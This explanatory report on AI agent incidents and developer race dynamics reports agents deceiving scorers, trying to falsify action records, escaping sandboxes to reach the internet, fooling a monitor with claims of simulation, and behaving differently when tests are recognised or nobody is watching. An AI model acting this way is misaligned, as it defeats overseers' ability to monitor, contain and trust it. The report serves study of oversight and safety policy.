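Newer models also seem to behave better. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, or tried to leave its sandbox:

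| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. If reward hacking in training is a main cause of such attacks, developers can reduce them by removing loopholes from training tasks. However, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

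AI systems may also be able to help fix alignment failures. In August 2026, automated researchers (AI systems that do alignment research) mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This gives some hope that alignment research can keep up with more capable models. But somebody has to identify a failure before an automated researcher can work on it, and Anthropic had not been closely tracking biased reasoning until it analysed these incidents. Mitigation may also reduce a failure without eliminating it.

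In its September 2026 system card, a document describing a model and its tests, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This is compatible with the simulation results, because the risk depends on how often a model misbehaves, what it could achieve by misbehaving, and the safeguards around it. But Anthropic is rating its own model, and it admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. Outside evaluators with full access would make such a rating more credible.

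### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of what investigators know about these incidents comes from the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but, as far as METR could tell, did not try to falsify their reasoning. METR suspects this is because OpenAI avoids rewarding or penalising models for what they write in their chains of thought. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans.

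OpenAI intends to monitor chains of thought more widely to prevent another such incident. But it has also said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, became harder to monitor. OpenAI is therefore relying more on a method of oversight that works less well on its most capable model, and investigators of a future incident might have less evidence, though none of this means that Astra is hiding anything.

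Readable reasoning can be misleading too. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through an AI monitor that reviews what Claude has done. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it was misled by Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. However, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was doing. Developers may therefore need some monitors that read the reasoning and others that ignore it.

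### Why neither kind of evidence is enough

The incidents do not show how often AI agents would misbehave in ordinary work. They happened during hacking tasks with classifiers missing, and many of the exercises had no permitted solution. Nobody knows how often these conditions would occur together outside a test. Anthropic thinks the harmful-action rates in its simulations are probably too high, because the AI system that ran them was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

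Tests that find no harmful behavior can understate the risk. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs. It would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without doing so. Given 100,000 similar tasks, it would be expected to do something harmful in about 1,000 of them. More runs would narrow this uncertainty, but only for situations the testers had thought of. Anthropic, for example, had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

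Another problem is that models may recognise tests. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. With real targets, they might have behaved better, or they might have convinced themselves that the targets were fake, as Mythos 5 did. It would be more dangerous if developers trusted a system that behaved well only because it had recognised a test. There is already a hint that models respond differently when observed. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

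Both kinds of evidence become less useful for a much more capable system. Some of the incidents ended well because the agents weren't skilled enough to do what they were attempting. The agent in AISI's test failed to win over a suspicious maintainer, and METR saw no sign that OpenAI's agents had erased the incriminating parts of their records by 13 July. A more capable agent might have succeeded at both, but it might also be better at recognising that a target is real and that nobody wants it attacked. Greater capability could therefore make harmful behaviour rarer but the remaining cases harder to notice and undo.

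AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits on its own. Testers can follow this advice without knowing a system's goals, but they have to build a sandbox that the system cannot escape. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access one day after the company resumed its tests.

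## Why a race leads developers to take risks they would rather avoid

Building a sandbox that a capable agent cannot escape takes time, and a developer that stops to build one may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Two developers are in an AI race when both would prefer to slow down together but each keeps going because of the other. Companies that compete and work fast because they like to are not in a race in this sense.

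This can happen even if everyone involved understands the danger. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain how. It also explains why a remedy that works in one race can fail or backfire in another.

### Three kinds of race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new system carefully or to hurry. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second, and higher is better.

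In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

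Promises to be careful help little here, because a developer that believed its rival's promise would still do better by hurrying. The remedy is to change the payoffs, and with these numbers a penalty of more than 1 point for hurrying would make care the better choice for both. Developers might also cooperate without a penalty if they expected to face the same choice many times, since each could respond to the other's haste in the next round. This would not work if a single win ended the race.

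The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A hurries | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each developer wants to be careful if the other will be. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to be careful, but also for both to hurry, because a developer that is careful alone gets only 1. A should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will be. The obstacle is mistrust, which the developers can overcome without penalties if each has reliable evidence of what the other is doing.

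In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The worst result for both is that neither swerves:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this game, by contrast, trusting a rival gives a developer a reason to hurry. A should hurry if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will be careful, so a developer that convincingly promises to be careful encourages its rival to hurry. A developer can also force its rival to be careful by committing to hurry, but if both do this, the result is disaster. The developers need to agree on which of them will be careful, perhaps by compensating that one.

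In a stag hunt, a company that announced it was slowing down would therefore encourage its rival to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the announcement would have no effect on the rival, and in chicken it would make the rival more likely to hurry. Which game AI developers are playing depends on how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how much haste increases the chance of one.

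### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

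A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers lowering its own level by a tiny amount *ε*:

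1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, since the winner's system is safe with probability *s* and the team then avoids losing *e*. The expected gain is therefore *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.
4. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*ne*). If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

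With *μ* = 1, the probability of a disaster is:

| | Maximum enmity (*e* = 1) | Half as much (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

No team gains when all of them take these risks. When two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions. But half of those wins end in disaster, so each team's expected result falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

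Adding teams increases the risk because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. When a fifth team joins, each of the others is less likely to build the system that goes wrong, but still gains no less from skipping a precaution. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. They also favour building trust and agreeing on common aims, which would reduce *e*, and directing research towards methods that depend more on skill than on taking risks, which would increase *μ*.

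The alarming figures assume extreme enmity between teams. Few people would consider a rival company's safe success as bad as human extinction. If a team thought it only a tenth as bad, *e* would be 0.1, and with *μ* = 1 there would be no risk unless more than ten teams were racing. The model is better evidence about which factors make a race more dangerous than about how dangerous any real race is.

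### How knowledge of rivals can increase the risk

One might expect teams to behave more sensibly if they knew more. In this model they take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give:

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% |
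| Everyone's | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When both teams also know each other's capability, the risk depends on how far ahead the leader is. The team in second place would give up all its precautions if that let it win, so the leader has to cut its precautions until its rival could not win even by taking none. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, so a team ahead by 0.1 accepts a 90% chance of disaster, while a team ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. A team that didn't know how close its rival was would not cut its precautions as far.

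More information can reduce the risk. If *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and a 67% chance when both know everyone's. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows any team's capability, including its own.

This result complicates the case for openness between developers. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. But their model is about knowledge of capabilities, and developers could reveal their precautions without revealing much else. For example, an inspector could confirm that a rival had tested its AI system properly without disclosing how well the system performed.

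### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

It seems obvious that a large enough catastrophe would make everyone slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not, because a player that holds back suffers the catastrophe too if its rival causes it. Tan's model has two players deciding whether to deploy AGI, which would give its first owner dominance over everyone else. The payoffs for deploying first (*L*) and for letting the rival do so (*F*) are

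*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

*V* is the value of a safe AGI, *S* is the share of it that the second player gets, *π* is the probability that the system is aligned, *D* is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* is the cost of deploying. The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision.

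For example, suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, *V* is 20 and *I* is 10:

| Cost of catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 0 |

Deploying first is better by 6 points in both rows, even though both players would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of *V* where this happens the "suicide region". Here, a player wants to deploy first whenever *V* is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive value for that player only if *V* is above 37.5 when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, or above 262.5 when it means a loss of 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the region larger.

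The algebra is correct, but it compares deploying first only with letting the rival do so, so the last column of the table does not affect the decision. Suppose that when one player holds back, there is some chance that the other will too, leaving both with 0. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, holding back is better when that chance is above 30%. If the loss is 1,000, a chance above 3% is enough. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once each player thinks its rival might also hold back.

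Tan contrasts this result with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. Their players have yet to decide whether to race, whereas Tan's assume that the rival is already accelerating. Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race for a similar reason. Both countries can expect to survive if neither strikes first, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes them more cautious.

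Developers who worry about safety may even race harder. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 70% chance, and that a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe with a loss of 100. The developer then expects a loss of 20 if it deploys first and 30 if its rival does. That difference of 10 gives it a reason to deploy first even if a safe AGI were worth almost nothing to it. The rival may also believe that its own system is the safer one, although they can't both be right.

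Tan considers changing the payoffs either by making the player that deploys first pay a separate penalty, so that the costs no longer cancel, or by guaranteeing the second player a share of the benefits. In the example where a catastrophe costs 100, either a penalty of 200 for a misaligned system or a 40% share for the second player would raise the value at which players rush to deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together.

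A penalty charged after a global catastrophe would be useless if nobody survived to collect it, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. The formula requires a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which no company could afford, but Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments.

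Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would slow the race by itself. If the accident only convinced the players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, they would behave as before. It might help more if it convinced each player that the other was now frightened enough to hold back.

### When fear of losing control favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It considers two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of researchers, while a winner that paused has no chance of losing control.

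A state gets 1 for a safe win and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. It gets −*C* if either state loses control. A state is more likely to win if it is more capable or if it races while the other pauses. A small advantage matters more when uncertainty about the technology (*σ*) is lower.

For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Its expected payoffs then depend on the cost of losing control:

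| *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When losing control is as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1), the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. At *C* = 5 it is a stag hunt, in which each state wants to pause if the other will. At *C* = 10 a state is better off pausing even if its rival races.

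A joint pause is stable if, for each state,

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both pause, *s* is the 85% chance that a racer's system is safe, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* measures how much speed a state gains by racing. In the example, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. By a second formula, a state should pause whatever its rival does if the cost is above about 8.9.

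The state that is behind can be harder to persuade to pause. Suppose one state would win 90% of the time if both paused. Once *C* is above about 1, that state should pause even if its rival races. The weaker state will race against it until *C* reaches about 3.7, because racing is its best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

The two models lead to different conclusions about a shared catastrophe because they rest on different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In the race Tan describes, a player that holds back does not change the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses might still win, and its system would then be safe.

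That view of a pause is optimistic, because a real pause might end before anyone had solved alignment, or delay for everyone the benefits that somebody in the model always receives. The threshold of 1.6 also seems too low to explain what states do now. Human extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good, so according to the model, governments should already want a joint pause. Either they think the risk is much lower than 15%, or they don't believe a pause would remove it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

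Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. They cite the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the AI safety institutes several governments then founded. But most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may be hurrying partly because it misunderstands its rival. That mistake alone can cause a race in a stag hunt, a situation where each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same.

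### An experiment with paired players

These models assume that players calculate well and care only about their payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and included 338 in the main analysis.

Each player played a company developing a technology and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

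A player who won or tied could still lose all their points to a setback, and choosing Unsafe made a setback more likely. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that they would be. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they raced.

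The rules help explain why a ninefold increase in the maximum risk had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 27 each when the maximum risk is 60%, and about 7 each when it is 90%. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe step. Even with a 90% maximum, that step carries only a 10% risk and raises the player's expected score to about 99. The rival can respond with two Unsafe steps, and so on. Although each step makes sense by itself, both players end up much worse off than if they had always chosen Safe.

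The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player had roughly twice the odds of doing the same. Players who chose Unsafe first were also somewhat more likely to choose it again later.

The evidence that falling behind affects players' choices is weaker, although Fernández Domingos and Han put falling behind in their title. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the round before, but this result was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). A simpler analysis, which did not treat this situation separately, showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm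 them.

The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that competition causes it, because every player had a rival. The players were not running companies, and they could earn a bonus of at most £5. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment does not test whether a catastrophe shared by everyone would deter them.

### Whether safety slows a developer down

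All these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety from its capability, and Tan assumes that a system becomes safer only if its developer waits. The trade-off is real for some precautions. For example, a developer that spends an extra month testing a finished model releases it a month later.

Other safety work also makes the product better. An AI agent that deletes a failing test when a customer wanted the program fixed is slightly misaligned, and it is also a poor programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that businesses have little use for systems they can't control. Neglecting safety can also slow a developer down. OpenAI had to pause some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

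The conclusion of *Racing to the Precipice* depends heavily on how much safety slows a team down. If *k* measures this effect and a team's score is *c* − *ks*, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*kne*). In the original model *k* is 1. With five teams and *μ* = *e* = 1, halving *k* reduces the risk from 80% to 60%, and at *k* = 0.2 the teams choose complete safety. Research that made precautions less of a delay could therefore reduce the risk without any agreement between rivals.

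The models also leave out companies' incentives to be careful, which Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discuss in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers prefer products that work safely, courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and a company with a reputation for accidents loses business. Askell and her colleagues still thought competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety.

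These rewards are strongest for preventing failures that customers notice. A bank will stop using an AI agent that keeps sending money to the wrong account. It has much less reason to care whether the developer's unreleased models can escape from their sandbox, and no easy way to find out.

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, though no insurer could cover a worldwide loss of control over AI. Customers, courts and reputation therefore give developers good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but much less reason to prevent rare disasters.

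### How much the winner gets

A race is worth running at great risk only if the winner gets far more than the loser. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause becomes stable when the harm from losing control reaches 1.6 if the winner's advantage is 1, but 0.8 is enough if the advantage is 0.7. In Tan's model, the rush to deploy disappears if the second player gets half the benefits.

Nobody knows whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines or make missile defence reliable, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. But they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had devised them. Others think spies would soon steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan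 and Kapoor expect, a few months' lead in the laboratory might make little difference to an army or an economy.

Developers and governments therefore have good reason to question the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive prize. But a false belief in such a prize could still start a race, because they act on what they expect to win. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments might hand more military decisions to AI to keep up, and that a country afraid of falling permanently behind might attack while it still could. None of the race models includes the damage from such a war, which would be another reason not to race.

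### Disagreement about the risk

The players in these models usually agree about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. The AI Impacts surveys found that real experts disagree about both, and there is no reason to think that company leaders and governments agree any more than experts do.

The player least worried about losing control of AI can determine how fast development goes. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if one of two equally capable states rates the harm from losing control at 10 and the other rates it at 1, the first pauses and the second races. Each is making the best choice by its own estimate, so better communication would help only if it changed the second state's estimate.

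Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose five developers each have a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 90% chance of recognising this. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse, and Tan connects it with developers who each trust their own safety work more than their rivals'.

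People within a state or a company also differ in how they view the risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments are made up of many people with their own aims. A president who faces an election within four years may care more about being ahead by then than about a danger that might come later. Similarly, a company's safety team may want to delay a release while its sales team wants to go ahead.

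Because developers disagree about the risks, evidence that convinced the least worried of the leading developers could be the most useful, since the others would then have less reason to hurry. Another alarming result may do little to change the behaviour of developers who are already cautious.

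## How competition has shaped what developers do

If developers are in a race, one would expect them to relax their precautions as rivals get close and rarely slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do, which fits this prediction. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also delayed models or stopped training without waiting for others to do the same, which fits it less well.

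The competition is close. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. A developer that held back a leading model for two months of extra testing would often have lost the lead before releasing it.

The same figures suggest that developers can recover after losing the lead. There are so few frontier developers that some of them must have lost it and regained it. Most race models end when one developer wins, but so far a developer that fell behind could be ahead again within months. That makes a short delay less damaging. A delay might become much more damaging if AI systems took over most AI research, because a small lead could then keep growing.

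### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI foresaw the problem early. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), it said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This would end a race by having one competitor drop out, but OpenAI decides whether any rival qualifies. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in September 2026 when, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

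OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company protects fewer people by refusing to help with hacking if criminals can already get that help from a careless company's model. But a second unprotected model can still do harm, especially if it is cheaper or more capable. And if every developer had such a clause and used it freely, safeguards across the industry would fall to the level of the least careful developer.

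Anthropic had pledged in its equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported in its headline that the change was "to avoid slowing development". The change removes the promise when rivals are close together, which is when the race models predict the most risk-taking. If leads usually last about seven weeks, a developer will seldom have one that it considers significant.

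These two policies are the best evidence that competition weakens commitments, because each makes a company's commitments depend on a rival's position or behaviour. They are weaker evidence about how companies act. A company that removes a promise it would have broken anyway becomes more honest without becoming more reckless, and Anthropic later slowed down even though its policy no longer required it to.

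A caption in The Business Times' opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for extra caution, then moved them as competition increased. A very similar article, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), says only that nine set thresholds, with no common benchmark. The Korea Times' version is safer to rely on because it claims less.

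OpenAI has also moved to tighten its rules. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This time it was responding to the break-in at Hugging Face and signs that Astra might have reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, whereas it had previously focused more on the finished model's release.

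### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before his stock options vested. This is a reason to believe he meant what he wrote, though it does not make his estimate of the danger right.

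According to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon accused Anthropic of racing to develop advanced AI first because it believed it was the only responsible developer. Tan's model of a race predicts this behaviour, since a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has more reason to hurry. If Coxon is right, hiring people who worry about AI would not by itself slow a company down.

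Colleagues agreed with him about the danger, but not all of them resigned. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, stayed even though he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, left and told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that nobody could oversee AI systems at the scale companies were training them, and that problems would appear too fast to fix.

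Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days with an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes his warning that within a year a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He did not announce that Anthropic would stop, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

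Amodei came closer to answering Coxon's charge in a second essay, on 30 November, where he defended Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains that the strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and then make rivals want to copy them, not to hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

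Competition could plausibly improve safety this way, but only for practices that recruits or customers can see and care about. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, objects that Anthropic could set the same example from second place, and that by racing for superintelligence it encourages others to race too. Mowshowitz says Amodei accepts that a company need not be in first place to set an example. Anthropic must therefore have other reasons for staying at the front, such as revenue, influence over governments or the ability to study the most capable models.

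### The pauses of 2026

After discovering in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed this work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold at that point, and it restarted the run on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations had continued throughout. Astra went on sale to its first customers on 3 September.

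OpenAI had used the pause to strengthen its research systems, but on 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused again, this time stopping training of its most capable models and any evaluation or other use of them that involved tools.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how this second pause ended. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. Agents used these weaknesses to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they should have been unable to contact. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1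 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access. The public did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October, about three weeks later.

OpenAI said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but there may be harder routes that a more capable model could find. The tests also showed that the August repairs had left a good deal unfixed. OpenAI, which alone decided when the first pause could end, had ended it too early.

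In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic had also paused some training in August, after finding that its own models had broken into three organisations. It said in a post on 31 August that for several weeks it had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises.

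Anthropic's next delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its models' weights, the numerical settings that a thief would need to copy a model. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

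When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. That gives people a little time to study the model before it helps build the next one. Safety, security and alignment research is exempt.

| Developer and date | What it stopped or held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months | Tests of its ability to find and exploit security flaws |
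| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face and warnings about Astra |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reaching the internet |
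| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced with the decision | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model because of concerns about safety and security. He implied that the delay showed companies could manage by themselves, without an industry-wide slowdown.

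OpenAI's training pauses came after its agents had escaped and, in the first case, harmed another company. Developers mostly delayed releases before the public was harmed, because tests had revealed signs of danger. This is roughly what one would expect from developers that take clear evidence of danger seriously but are reluctant to stop without it. It is better than the simplest race model predicts, but it would not be enough to protect against a danger that gave no warning or whose first sign was irreversible harm.

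### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing power as running it. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer that added this monitoring could do about 17% less of the monitored work. This is a real but moderate trade-off between safety and speed, and a company also has to consider the damage to its business if its agents attack a partner.

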